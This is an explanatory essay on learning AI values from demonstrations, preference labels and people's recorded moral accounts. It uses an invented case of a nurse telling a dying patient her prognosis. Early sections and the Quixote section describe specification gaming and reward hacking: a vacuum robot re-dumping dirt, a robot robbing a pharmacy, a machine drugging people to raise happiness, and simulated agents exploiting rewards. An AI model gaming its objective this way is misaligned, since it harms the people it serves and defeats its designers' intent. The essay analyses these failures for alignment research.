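# Learning AI values from recorded human moral reasoning and life narratives

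## Three ways to teach an AI system human values

Value learning means giving an artificial intelligence (AI) system aims inferred from human data instead of written by hand. Researchers can record what people do, ask people which of two options is better, or collect what people say and write about the moral decisions they have faced. The best-established methods use the first two kinds of data. Accounts of moral decisions are longer and messier, and seem much more informative, but they are harder to trust because people forget, tidy up their stories and misjudge their own motives.

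### Why not write the values down?

A reward function is a rule that gives each outcome or response a number, higher for better. A policy is a rule, explicit or learned, that determines what an agent does in each situation. In reinforcement learning, the programmer normally supplies the reward function, and the system learns by trial and error a policy that scores well on it. But a policy can score well and still produce a bad result. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) repeats a textbook example in which a vacuum robot is rewarded for cleaning up dirt, so its best policy is to keep dumping out the same dirt and cleaning it up again. In an example from Georgia Tech's *Using Stories to Teach Human Values to Artificial Agents* (2016), a robot whose only goal is to fetch a prescription as fast as possible would do best to rob the pharmacy.

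Adding prohibitions helps less than one might hope. *The Value Learning Problem* (Soares, 2015) discusses an early proposal for a machine that maximises the positive emotions it can recognise in human faces and voices. A powerful enough machine would do well on that goal by building vast numbers of cheap animatronic dolls with happy faces. If the programmers then required real humans, the machine could drug them, and if drugs were forbidden, it could stimulate the pleasure centres of their brains directly. Each prohibition rules out one method, and the machine switches to another that is still allowed, because its goal hasn't changed. This is a thought experiment about a machine far more capable than any of its time, but Soares also gives a real example. In 2002 a simple search algorithm, set to evolve an oscillating circuit, turned the tracks on its own circuit board into a makeshift radio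 and amplified signals from nearby machines, which the experimenters had not thought to rule out.

Soares compares teaching values to teaching a program to recognise cats. Hardly anyone could write down a formal test for whether a video contains a cat, but programmers can train a recogniser on labelled examples, and the same may be true of values. The AI safety researchers Irving and Askell give another reason to use examples. People may be unable to specify precise rules behind their intuitions about values, even when those intuitions are correct, but they can still judge particular cases.

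Some developers still use written principles. In constitutional AI, a developer writes a short list of principles, and a language model (a program that learns to produce text from a very large amount of it) generates training data by judging possible responses against the list. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) objects that such principles are vague, and that when several apply to one response there is no way to tell which should take priority. It cites "The AI should always do the right thing" and "The AI should be fun", which both won broad support in one public consultation. It is hard to see how either would change what a model does.

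### Demonstrations

A demonstration is a record of what a person did in a situation, from which a learner infers what the person was aiming at. The classic method is inverse reinforcement learning, which Ng and Russell (2000) set out in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for behaviour that scores well on a given reward function, whereas the inverse version starts from the behaviour and looks for a reward function that would make it the best thing to do. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* gives the example of driving, where an algorithm uses records of human drivers to estimate how much each feature of a drive should count in the reward.

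A programmer could also skip the inference and have the machine copy what the drivers did. The argument for recovering the reward function is that it carries over better to new conditions, where the copied movements might be useless.

The method relies on the strong assumption that the person acts at least roughly as well as possible by their own standards. Observing someone who is tired, mistaken or under pressure will lead to wrong conclusions. Even perfect behaviour generally fits many reward functions, so the algorithm needs another basis for choosing among them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also point out that a person who makes coffee efficiently while a robot watches is a poor teacher. A better one would explain the steps, and show the robot where the spare coffee is and what to do if someone has left the pot on the hot plate too long. Standard inverse reinforcement learning doesn't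 include this kind of teaching, because its data consist of someone simply doing the task.

People usually demonstrate good behavior to a language model by writing the responses it should give to requests. Developers then train the model directly on these examples, without trying to infer a reward function.

### Preference labels

Few people could steer a many-jointed simulated robot through a backflip, but most can tell which of two attempts looks more like one. A preference label records which of two options or responses a person judges better. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) showed that a simulated robot can learn from such labels. Contractors watched pairs of video clips, each one to two seconds long, and marked the better one, marked the two as equal, or passed. They typically took three to five seconds to answer. The researchers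 fitted a reward function to predict the labels, while the robot trained to score well on that function and produced new clips for people to compare. The robot learned the backflip with about an hour of human time.

The database stored the two clips and which one the contractor preferred. It had no field for the contractor's reasons, which weren't needed to teach a backflip.

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied the method to OpenAI's GPT-3. They hired 40 contractors, who wrote demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts and ranked the model's outputs for about 33,000. A reward model learned to predict the rankings, and the language model was then trained to produce outputs that the reward model scored highly. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Raters preferred a version with 1.3 billion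 parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. The researchers noted that they had aligned the model to the "stated preferences of a specific group of people", mostly the contractors and the researchers themselves, rather than to human values at large. Klingefjord and colleagues add that RLHF is very hard to audit, since nobody can easily trace how one comparison among thousands affected a given answer.

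### Recorded accounts

A recorded account is any text or transcript in which a person describes or justifies a moral decision. Accounts come in three forms, which often overlap in one document.

A case narrative is an account of one situation that called for a moral decision, often with a verdict attached. *Case Repositories* (2023), a proposal to guide AI systems by judgements on a collection of cases, describes case studies as the backbone of teaching in law and ethics. *Case Law Grounding* (2023) notes that hospital staff use moral case deliberation to reflect on ethical situations. Some case narratives are only a sentence long. One well-known dataset pairs single sentences, such as one about pushing an elderly man in a wheelchair to the ground, with labels such as "unacceptable". Klingefjord and colleagues think cases this simple give little help with the ambiguous questions people bring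 to a language model.

A stated reason is the consideration a person gives for a choice or verdict. Klingefjord and colleagues set out to collect such reasons with a chatbot, which interviewed 500 Americans about what an AI system should attend to when it answers, for example, a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. The interviews were based on the philosopher Charles Taylor's definition of values as criteria that people use in choosing and that are not merely instrumental. Someone picking a restaurant in which to reconnect with an old friend may want it to be open for business and intimate. Only intimacy counts as a value on this definition, because it relates to what the person cherishes in the friendship.

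A life narrative is a person's story of their own life, written or told in an interview. It covers many decisions and, more importantly, connects them. *AI and My Values* (2026) is about language models that draw out people's values from casual conversation. It includes a question about the best and worst choices of a person's life and how they affected who the person is now. The forum post *AI that represents you can't be neutral* treats a whole autobiography as data. A model gets the first half and has to answer questions about what the author does in the second.

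### One decision, three records

An invented case shows how the records differ. A woman is dying in hospital, and her family asks a nurse not to tell her the prognosis. When the woman asks the nurse directly, the nurse tells her.

The ward's log of the act might read: "Wed 15:40. Patient asked about prognosis. Informed by nurse on duty."

A rater who has never met any of these people reads two short descriptions. In one, the nurse answers the question, and in the other she evades it. The rater marks answering as better than evading.

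Two years later the nurse writes her own account:

> Her son stopped me in the corridor on Monday and asked me not to tell her she was dying. He said it would finish her. I said I'd do my best, which I suppose he took as a promise. On Wednesday she asked me whether she was going to get better, and I said no. She asked how long, and I said weeks. I've always told people that patients have a right to know, but a month earlier a man on the same ward asked me much the same thing and I told him to wait for the doctor, so that can't have been my only reason. She'd already asked twice without getting an answer, and I think she knew. She wanted to get her sister over in time. I'd tell her again, but I'm sorry about the son. I should have gone to him first, and he heard it from her instead.

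| Record | What it contains | What it omits |
|---|---|---|
| Log of the act (a demonstration) | The patient's question, the fact that the nurse answered it, the time | The son's request, the alternatives, the nurse's reasons, what came of it |
| Rater's mark (a preference label) | A ranking of telling above evading | The rater's reasons, how close the call was, any option outside the pair |
| Nurse's account (a case narrative with stated reasons) | The request, her half-promise, the sister, an earlier case in which she did the opposite, her regret | Whatever she has forgotten or never noticed, the son's and the patient's own views, ward routine that she takes for granted |

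The nurse now thinks it would have been best to go to the son and then to the patient, but this option appears only in her account. The rater could not choose it because it was not in the pair. A learner that had only the log, and assumed she acted as well as possible by her own standards, would conclude that she wanted everything she did. She stands by the telling but regrets the order of events.

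Her account also does not explain some things, such as what a ward is or why a nurse might defer to a doctor. Riedl (2016), in *Computational Narrative Intelligence*, identifies this as a general difficulty for machines that learn from stories. Storytellers leave out what they expect the listener to know, and they tend to tell stories about unusual events. News reports of bank robberies focus on what made each robbery different, so a machine that read nothing else would never learn what most robberies have in common.

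### The case for accounts, and three worries

Riedl nonetheless advocates using stories. He argues that they can state their characters' thoughts, which an observer of behaviour normally cannot see, and that people need no training to tell stories. In *Using stories to teach human values to artificial agents* (2016), he and Brent Harrison proposed teaching machines a culture's tacit values by having them read its stories. Harrison argued in WABE's *Ga. Tech Scientists, Don Quixote Teach Robots Human Values* that instilling values by demonstration would take a great many demonstrations, whereas stories are plentiful.

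Advocates of cases have a more political argument. People who would never agree on a principle about truth-telling may well agree about this nurse and this patient. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes the hope that many such agreements could guide an AI system in finer detail than a company's list of principles, and with more room for differences between communities. Its author has since begun working with researchers on case-based alignment. Klingefjord and colleagues make a similar claim about reasons, and 89.1 per cent of their participants felt that the process had represented them well. That figure measures the participants' satisfaction, and the researchers left training a model on the results for later work.

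Proponents argue that an account like the nurse's includes the context she acted in, her motives, what she weighed on either side, and what she would now do differently. A learner can still ignore most of this. *Learning Norms from Stories* (2019) describes an earlier method as much like learning from demonstration, with stories in place of the demonstrations. A machine that learns this way could take little from the nurse's account beyond the sequence of events.

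The whole approach raises three philosophical worries. Moral judgement may not reduce to principles, in which case any rule a learner extracts from the nurse's decision may fail with the next patient. People may be unable to state the values they judge by, so the nurse's written account could omit her actual reason. People also do not always act as they say, so a model trained on their accounts may learn the values they profess rather than the ones they act on.

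Language models have already been trained on many such accounts, since novels, memoirs, advice columns and court judgments are all ordinary training text. A large model probably has some idea why a nurse might tell a dying woman the truth. But as Soares observed before such models existed, a system that can work out what people intended need not act on it. The training text also includes stories that set a bad example. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), a report from the AI company Anthropic, suggests that when safety training doesn't cover a kind of situation, a model tends to fall back on expectations formed from its original training text, including science fiction in which AI systems behave badly. It remains an open question what further training on deliberately chosen accounts adds, but Kutasov and colleagues report that teaching a model to explain why some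 actions are better can do more than demonstrations alone.

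## What acts, labels and reasons each tell a learner

Several different motives could have led the nurse to tell the dying woman the truth. To infer the nurse's values from her act, a learner must assume something about how people's choices depend on their values. The usual assumption is that people mostly choose what is better by their own standards but sometimes make mistakes, and that they make fewer mistakes when one option is much better. Researchers call such people noisily rational.

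### The two formulas

Suppose a person chooses an act a from a set of possible acts. In the noisily rational model behind much of inverse reinforcement learning, the probability that she chooses it is:

P(a) = exp(β × V(a)) / Σ exp(β × V(b))

V(a) is the value of act a to her, meaning the reward she can expect from it. The exponential function, exp, turns any number into a positive one and rises steeply. β (beta) measures how reliably she picks the better act. Σ is the sum over every act b she could have chosen, including a, and dividing by this sum makes the probabilities add up to 1. Because the sum is the same for every act, researchers often say that an act's probability is proportional to exp(β × V).

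If telling is worth 2 to the nurse and evading is worth 1, she tells half the time when β is 0, about 73 per cent of the time when β is 1, and more than 99 per cent of the time when β is 5. Inverse reinforcement learning runs this calculation backwards, from her acts to her values. It can't recover β and V separately, because they only appear multiplied together. A strong preference acted on carelessly can therefore produce the same record as a weak one acted on carefully.

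For preference labels, the standard formula is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from a statistics paper of 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Here A and B are the two options, and r(A) and r(B) are the numbers that the reward function gives them. If the numbers are equal, the probability is one half. A lead of 1 for option A gives 73 per cent, and a lead of 3 gives 95 per cent. This is really the first formula again, with only two options in the set and β fixed at 1. (Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by exp(r(A)) turns one into the other.)

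The probabilities depend only on the difference between the two rewards. Adding ten to every reward changes none of them, so a learner can't tell from the labels whether either option was good. If a rater finds both replies to the patient cruel and picks the less cruel one, the label is the same as if both had been kind.

In moral studies the reward is often a weighted sum of features. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people which of two fictional patients should get the only available kidney. They described each patient by a few features, such as years of life gained and number of dependents. The learner multiplies each feature by a weight, totals the results for each patient, and puts the difference between the totals into the Bradley-Terry formula. Fitting the model finds the weights that best explain a person's choices. The model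 can represent the person's views on alcohol, age or waiting one's turn only as one number per feature.

### Why choices leave values open

In inverse reinforcement learning, many reward functions fit the same behaviour. The learner can resolve some of this ambiguity by watching the person in enough different environments. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, described a kind of ambiguity that remains even then.

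Armstrong and Mindermann model a person as a reward function R, which is what she wants, and a planner p, which turns her wants into acts and includes all her biases and mistakes. The learner observes only the resulting policy, π = p(R), and has to infer both parts from it. This is a bit like having to name two numbers when told only that their product is 12. They prove that for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. The proof is one line long, since a planner can produce the same policy whatever the person wants.

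This allows some odd explanations of the nurse's behavior. She might want nothing and tell patients the truth automatically. She might want to do exactly what she does at each moment and never make a mistake. Or she might want the opposite of everything she does and always act against what she wants. Each explanation fits her record perfectly. A longer record would not help, because Armstrong and Mindermann already assume that the learner knows what the person would do in every situation.

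Preferring the simplest explanation does not help the learner reject these silly ones, because they are very simple. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation, and a few extra lines of code are enough to build any of the three from the policy itself. A sensible explanation has to describe the person's actual biases in detail. In one experiment that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of what those people wanted would have to include that difference. Worse, every sensible explanation has a counterpart of about the same length in which both the wants and the planner are reversed.

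Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that sensible explanations are longer than silly ones, and they support this with informal arguments. Their results about simplicity hold only for programming languages that are "reasonable" in a sense they define. Their result about planners doesn't depend on any of this. If a machine assumes nothing about the planner, then whatever it does on a person's behalf, she might have a reward function by which its conduct falls short of the best possible by at least half as much as the worst possible conduct would.

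They propose adding what they call normative assumptions, which are assumptions about what people tend to want or what counts as a mistake. Observation alone can't supply these, but people make them about each other all the time and largely agree. Noisy rationality is one such assumption. It works well enough when mistakes are random but badly when they are systematic, because the learner will conclude that someone who makes the same mistake every day wants the result.

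The nurse's answer to a question about her motives is also an act, so asking her doesn't avoid the problem. A perverse enough planner could make her say "autonomy" because she cares nothing for it. A learner can use her words only if it assumes that people's reports of their motives are connected to their actual motives. Most people would accept that assumption in some form, but what the learner infers about her values depends a good deal on how strong a connection it assumes.

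Even with sensible assumptions about the planner, values can be hard to separate because they often lead to the same act. Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, tried to recover the weights that simulated travellers gave to different values from their routes through a road network modelled on Shanghai's. This was harder because the values were correlated, so a route that did well on one often did well on another. Honesty and respect for a patient's autonomy overlap in the same way on a hospital ward. In one experiment, language models also learned two different values from the same demonstrations.

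### Reasons as one more kind of choice

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) argue in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* that a learner can interpret almost any human feedback with the first formula. The learner needs to know which options the person was choosing from and what robot behaviour each option corresponds to. They call this correspondence a grounding.

Jeon and colleagues' best example is the off switch. Someone who switches off a robot could have let it carry on instead. The learner can therefore treat the act as a choice between the robot carrying on and the robot stopping where it is, and conclude that the person probably preferred it to stop. They interpret demonstrations, physical corrections and even the state of a room in the same way. If there is a spotless carpet between the robot and its goal, people have probably been walking round it.

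A rater who compares two clips can see both options, but a learner given a demonstration has to guess what else the person could have done. Jeon and colleagues warn that a wrong guess can spoil the inference. The nurse, for example, missed a chance to speak to the son first. If the learner counts that as one of her options, it treats her not taking it as evidence that she thought it worse. If the learner leaves it out, it learns nothing about how she judged it, and in neither case does it learn that she regrets her choice.

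The scheme treats language as instruction. When a person says "avoid the rug", the grounding is the set of all paths that stay off the rug. The learner can also consider what the person might have said instead. A robot that never moves would obey "Do not go into the water", but someone who wanted the robot to stay still would have said so.

Reasons are harder to fit in because a statement like "She had a right to know" doesn't specify which path a robot should take. One could ground it in all the courses of action it supports, meaning every way of treating patients in which those who ask get an answer. This works only if the learner considers enough different situations. If it considers only patients on this ward who ask, "she had a right to know" and "I don't lie to patients" may support exactly the same acts, and the learner would lose the distinction the nurse expressed.

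People's motives for giving reasons also make those reasons harder to learn from. Jeon and colleagues assume that a person chooses what to say for its effect on the robot's behavior. The nurse wrote her account two years later for human readers, and she may have wanted to be understood, to be forgiven, or to stay out of trouble with the hospital. She was choosing among all the reasons she could decently have given, and the one that best served those aims may not have been her true reason.

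Jeon and colleagues also show how to combine different kinds of feedback. If each piece depends only on the reward function and random noise, the learner can multiply the probabilities. In the environments they tested, demonstrations were the most informative early on, and comparisons became more useful later for fine adjustments. The nurse's act and her reason can't be combined this way if she found the reason afterwards to suit what she had done. The two are then not independent, and multiplying their probabilities counts the act twice.

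A simpler approach is to treat a stated reason as imperfect evidence of a person's motive. The learner then needs to know how often people name a motive when they have it, and how often they name it when they don't.

### What the nurse's reason is worth

Suppose the nurse had one of five motives, and that before she acts each is equally likely: honesty, the patient's autonomy, hospital rules, compassion, or fear of a complaint from the family. Suppose also that only the first three would lead her to tell. (Real motives come mixed, and compassion sometimes favours the truth, but the sums are easier this way.)

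She tells the patient, which rules out compassion and fear of complaint. The other three explanations were equally likely before and all predicted what she did, so each now has a probability of one third. If she tells ten more patients in the same circumstances, those probabilities will stay the same.

Now she gives her reason, and says "autonomy". Suppose first that people in her position are fairly candid. They name their true motive 80 per cent of the time and each of the other four 5 per cent of the time. Because the three remaining motives are equally likely, the learner can compare how well each predicts her answer:

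0.80 / (0.80 + 0.05 + 0.05) = 0.89

The probability that she acted out of respect for autonomy rises from one third to 0.89. But suppose instead that "autonomy" is what nurses learn to say in training. They say it 90 per cent of the time when it is their motive, and 60 per cent of the time when it isn't:

0.90 / (0.90 + 0.60 + 0.60) = 0.43

| Motive | Before she acts | After she tells | She says "autonomy", and people are candid | She says "autonomy", and most people would |
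|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.06 | 0.29 |
| Patient's autonomy | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.89 | 0.43 |
| Hospital rules | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.06 | 0.29 |
| Compassion | 0.20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fear of complaint | 0.20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Nurses who are moved by autonomy say so 90 per cent of the time in the second case, compared with 80 per cent in the first. Their answer is still much weaker evidence in the second case, because so many other nurses give it too. The strength of the evidence depends on how much more likely people are to give a reason when it is true than when it is false. They are sixteen times as likely in the first case and one and a half times as likely in the second. If everyone said "autonomy" whatever their motive, the probability that a nurse was moved by autonomy would stay at one third after hearing the answer.

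A learner that treats stated reasons as candid when people are repeating their training will assign 89 per cent probability to a conclusion that is true 43 per cent of the time. This is worse than having no stated reason, because a learner given only the act still treats three motives as possible. The problem can arise in practice, since psychologists have good evidence that the reasons people give are often not their real ones.

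Acts can also separate the motives, if the right situation comes up. For example, if a patient says she would rather not know how long she has to live, a nurse who cares about autonomy will respect that, while one who thinks patients should always hear the truth may tell her anyway. A learner could gain as much from one such observation as from a candid answer. But such patients may be rare, and a learner that works from records has to wait for one. Anyone can ask the nurse for her reason, or what she would do with such a patient, without waiting.

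### Asking the same question again

The formulas allow for some inconsistency, but they treat the underlying values as fixed. Boerstler and colleagues tested how steady moral choices are by showing people 60 pairs of kidney patients in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. They repeated six pairs throughout, shuffling the order of the patients and features so that people would not recognise the repeats. They analysed the answers of 19 people in a first study and 52 in a second.

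When one patient had a clear advantage, people almost always gave the same answer. On the controversial pairs, they departed from their usual answer around 10 to 18 per cent of the time. Only 5 of the 52 people in the second study always gave the same answer on each of the six pairs.

Carelessness doesn't seem to explain this inconsistency. People took longer over the answers that went against their usual choice, in one case 13.7 seconds on average against 9.1. They were also less consistent when their fitted weights gave the two patients similar totals. The Bradley-Terry model predicts this, since a small difference in reward makes the probability of choosing either patient close to one half. Some inconsistency therefore fits the model, and even helps identify which decisions are close.

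Boerstler and colleagues then looked for changes in the weights themselves. They fitted a separate model to each session and compared the models' predictions for every possible pair of patients. In the second study, with one common type of model, predictions from two sessions with the same person matched on about 80 per cent of pairs, not much more than the figure of about 73 per cent for two different people. For a simulated chooser who always followed a fixed list of rules, the predictions matched on about 89 per cent. The gap between 80 and 89 suggests that people change how they decide from day to day, but random slips may account for some of it, because the simulated chooser made none.

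A later, larger study, *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), analysed 404 people who had completed at least three sessions, with eight features per patient. On average, people changed their answers 6 to 20 per cent of the time, depending on the pair, and more often when the pair involved more trade-offs. Models trained on the choices of the least stable people made more errors in predicting those choices. When a separate model was fitted to each person, the error rate was 16 percentage points higher for the least stable people than for the most stable. In most comparisons, errors for the least stable group also grew with time since training.

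Some people relied more and more on the one feature they cared about most. Keswani and colleagues offer two explanations. These people may have been getting tired and taking a short cut, in which case a developer should probably ignore the change. Or they may have been working out what they really thought, in which case the developer should learn from their later answers. The choices look the same either way, and Keswani and colleagues conclude that this is a fundamental limitation of learning from choices. They call for "richer reasoning-based data".

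Their study shows that the gap exists, but not that reasons would fill it. A person who chose differently on Thursday might sincerely say that she had thought about the children, when in fact she was only tired. Reasons may be unstable too. Neither kidney study reports whether people who explained the same choice twice gave the same explanation, though this would be fairly easy to find out.

There is better evidence that people's explanations have a structure that the simple models lack. For *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), Keswani and several of the same researchers interviewed twenty people about who should get a kidney and why. People gave different importance to the same features, and many described using rules of thumb to simplify the decision. Some changed their minds, and some were unsure of their answers. A weighted sum poorly describes someone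 who ignores drinking below a certain level, or who considers dependents only to break a tie. It may still predict most of that person's choices but fail on the patients for whom the rule matters.

### Five minutes of questions

*Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2023) compared how much can be learned from people's own words and from labels when both take the same amount of the person's time. The study's 388 participants each had five minutes to convey their preferences in one of three areas: which online articles they would like to read, which strings of text look like valid email addresses, and when it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread.

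Some people wrote a paragraph about their preferences. Others answered open questions or yes-or-no questions from GPT-4, or judged specific cases it made up. For the articles only, two further groups labelled real examples from a large collection. Everyone then judged new cases, and GPT-4 predicted each person's answers from what that person had said or labelled. The researchers scored the predictions by the probability GPT-4 gave to the person's actual answer, with extra credit for methods that worked quickly.

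For the articles, open questions did significantly better than labelled examples. This is evidence in favour of words, since labels are supposed to be the efficient option. Unlike a label, which covers one article, an answer about hobbies covers many.

The moral part of the study gives much less support. It had 121 participants, about 30 for each method. Every kind of questioning did significantly better than no information about the person, but Li and colleagues found no significant advantage over the written paragraphs. With so few people per group, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference. Li and colleagues also had no ready-made collection of bread-stealing cases, so they could not repeat the comparison with labelled examples from the articles. The closest substitute was the group that judged cases GPT-4 had invented. They describe their moral task as very simplistic,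 and judging bread theft is very different from making moral decisions in a hospital.

The paragraphs people wrote can miss exceptions, because people tend to state a rule with the usual cases in mind and notice an exception only when they meet one. People who wrote about stealing bread at first rated how well they had covered their preferences at 5.4 out of 7 on average, but lowered this to 4.8 after seeing the new cases. In the email task, one person wrote that an address should end in .com or co.uk, then accepted one that ended in .edu.

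The test measured how well GPT-4 could predict verdicts. A stated reason could be wrong about a person's motives and still help GPT-4 predict the verdicts in the test set. For example, the nurse who says "autonomy" but actually follows hospital rules will be easy to predict from that reason until the rules change.

### Should preferences be the target at all?

All the methods so far treat a person's preferences as the thing to learn, and differ only in how they find them. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), by Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, challenges the assumption that preferences are the right thing to learn. Words such as "cruel" or "dignified" both describe and judge an act, and a ranking loses the description. A single scale of reward also assumes that a person can always trade one value against another, but she may have no settled way to weigh honesty against mercy. And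 the theory of rational choice requires only that preferences be consistent, not that they be acceptable, so a consistently spiteful person counts as rational.

"Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment" proposes that an AI system should follow standards suited to its social role, negotiated and agreed on by the people affected. On a hospital ward, patients, families and staff would work out together how an assistant should handle a question about a prognosis, and the replies that raters like best would not settle it. This makes recorded accounts more useful, because people can hardly negotiate a standard without giving each other reasons. Preferences would still matter, though. If the families and nurses still disagree at the end, they will have to vote or bargain, and both depend on what people prefer.

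There are strong, mostly practical reasons to keep labels. They are quick to collect. The kidney decisions in the second study by Boerstler and colleagues took 8.5 seconds on average, so five minutes would produce about 35 of them. Labels are also easy to compare. If two raters mark the same pair differently, they disagree, whereas someone has to interpret two written accounts to tell whether they conflict, and the interpreter's own values may influence that judgment. Researchers can also check labels by asking the same question again. The kidney studies could measure people's inconsistency only because each answer was a choice between two patients.

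Labels are also easy to aggregate. OpenAI trained a single reward model on all its contractors' rankings, whereas it is hard to imagine how to average that many nurses' accounts. But averaging can hide how certain the raters are. If 60 per cent of them prefer telling, everyone may find it a close call, or there may be two camps that are both quite certain. The Bradley-Terry model fits the same small difference in reward in both cases.

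Labels can carry more information than they usually do. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which each person compares two courses of action once for each value on a list and once overall. A rater might mark telling the truth as more honest, evading the question as kinder, and telling the truth as better overall. The learner then estimates what each value means in practice and how much weight different groups of people give it, so the views of opposed groups need not be averaged together.

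The researchers tested the method only on simulated societies. It also makes the strong assumptions that someone has listed the values beforehand, that people roughly agree on what each one means, and that the overall preference is a weighted sum. The method cannot represent a consideration missing from the list, such as the dying woman's wish to see her sister in time. One remedy would be to first ask a few nurses what they say they consider, then have many more label pairs in which those considerations conflict.

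## From case narratives to a trained model

A language model can train on the nurse's account by learning to predict its words, but this doesn't determine which parts of the account the model should act on. Researchers who want to teach something more definite have to convert accounts into another form. They have turned stories into rewards, anecdotes into labelled sentences, cases into precedents, and interviews into short descriptions of values. The choice of form determines how much of the original account the model can learn from.

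### Stories as rewards

Quixote, a system that Riedl and Harrison built at Georgia Tech, turns a set of stories about one activity into a reward function. *Learning From Stories* (Harrison and Riedl, 2016) tests it on a bank robbery, starting from 60 stories in which online workers described how they thought a robbery would go. The workers used simple sentences with one verb each, no pronouns, and two named characters, John the robber and Sally the teller. In one story John shows Sally his gun, she hands over the money, he leaves, she calls the police, and they catch him.

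The software groups sentences with similar meanings into events and discards the rest. It then works out from the stories how the events can follow one another. The result is usually a plot graph, which consists of the events, arrows showing which must come before which, and links between events that never occur in the same story. A plot graph allows many stories that nobody told. The 60 robbery stories led to about 350,000 plots, most of which contain the same events in a slightly different order.

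Quixote next connects the plots to the 97 possible actions in a simulated bank. It converts the words of each event and the name of each action into numbers, calculates how similar each event is to each action, and deletes events that don't resemble any action closely enough. From the remaining plots it builds a tree, in which each path from the root to a tip is one complete plot. An action that moves the story along a branch earns 2 points multiplied by its similarity to the event, and any other action loses 1 point. The tree also keeps track of progress, so that an agent can't earn points forever by repeatedly entering and leaving the bank.

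Agents trained without stories behaved strangely. When the only reward was for John leaving with the money, he walked in, opened the till himself and left without dealing with Sally or the police. When any ending earned the reward, the police arrived at once and arrested him before he had taken anything. With Quixote's rewards and a person matching events to actions by hand, the characters acted out one of the collected plots. Automatic matching was less reliable. On the strictest setting, only three plots remained, and they left out the police because the software found no action that matched the sentences about them. On the loosest setting, 2,936 plots remained, but the agent earned points for showing Sally the gun at irrelevant moments.

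Georgia Tech's announcement, *Using stories to teach human values to artificial agents*, explained that Quixote rewards an agent for acting like a story's protagonist. In the bank robbery stories, the protagonist is the robber. The method cannot tell good conduct from bad, so bad conduct is excluded only if the people who choose the stories leave it out.

In *Towards Learning From Stories*, Harrison and Riedl (2016) used a more wholesome example, fetching medicine from a pharmacy. This time they drew the plot graph by hand, and it allowed 213 stories. The agent earned up to 10 points for each event, in proportion to the share of stories that contained it, so an event in half of the stories would earn 5. It lost 1 point for anything outside the stories. The agent learned to see a doctor, withdraw money, buy the strong drug and go home. If two attempts to get a prescription failed, it bought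 a weaker drug that didn't need one.

Theft never appeared in the stories, so it carried the same one-point penalty as a step down the street. Harrison and Riedl had included the weaker drug because, without it, an agent that failed to get a prescription could have finished only by stealing. In a remark quoted on the forum page *[Link] Using Stories to Teach Human Values to Artificial Agents*, Riedl explained that Quixote had not learned "do not steal" but simply preferred not to steal after imitating its stories.

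In *Learning from Stories*, a separate paper from the similarly titled robbery study, Harrison, Banerjee and Riedl asked people to watch replays of the pharmacy task. In 74 of 108 comparisons, viewers judged the Quixote agent more humanlike than an agent rewarded only for bringing the drugs home. They chose the other agent in 20 and saw no difference in 14. However, viewers were judging how closely the agents resembled people, so an agent that convincingly imitated a bank robber would also score well.

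Riedl argued for stories partly because they can state what the characters think, but Quixote discards almost all of this. The nurse's sentence "I think she knew" doesn't describe anything an agent could do in a simulated hospital, so Quixote would delete it, along with the nurse's regret.

*Story Shaping* (2023) replaced the tree of plots with a knowledge graph, a set of facts written as "subject, relation, object", such as "John, holds, bag". The agent builds one graph from a sample story and another from the text game it is playing, and earns a reward for making the second more like the first. This works better than the tree when the story's events don't match the actions available in the game. The reward still depends on resemblance to the story, regardless of what the characters were thinking.

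### Goofus and Gallant

*Goofus & Gallant* is a comic strip in the American children's magazine *Highlights*. Gallant always behaves properly and Goofus never does, so the character in each panel shows whether the behaviour is acceptable. For *Learning Norms from Stories*, Riedl, Harrison and two colleagues took 1,387 sentences from strips published between 1995 and 2017 and replaced the characters' names with pronouns. They trained several models on half of the sentences to tell acceptable behaviour from unacceptable. The best model, a version of the language model BERT, classified 90.8 per cent of the other half correctly. Twenty people who tried the same task agreed with the strip 81.8 per cent of the time. The model may have scored higher because it had learned how this particular strip works.

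The researchers then tested BERT on plot ideas from *Plotto*, a 1920s handbook for fiction writers, without further training. It was right 74.1 per cent of the time, but a simpler model trained on *Plotto* itself was right 73.7 per cent of the time while doing little better than chance. Accuracy can be misleading when one label is much more common than the other, because a model can score well by nearly always guessing the common one. The Matthews correlation coefficient allows for this, and is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. The simpler model scored 0.06 on this measure and BERT scored 0.34, compared with BERT's 0.82 on the comic strip. Some of what BERT learned from *Goofus and Gallant* carried over to *Plotto*, but much less than its accuracy suggests.

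Even this was a fairly easy test. The researchers removed *Plotto*'s openly racist and misogynistic plots, then kept only those on which at least four of five labellers agreed, which cut 900 plots to 555. They had also asked the labellers to consider whether the behaviour would be surprising, though surprising behaviour isn't always wrong.

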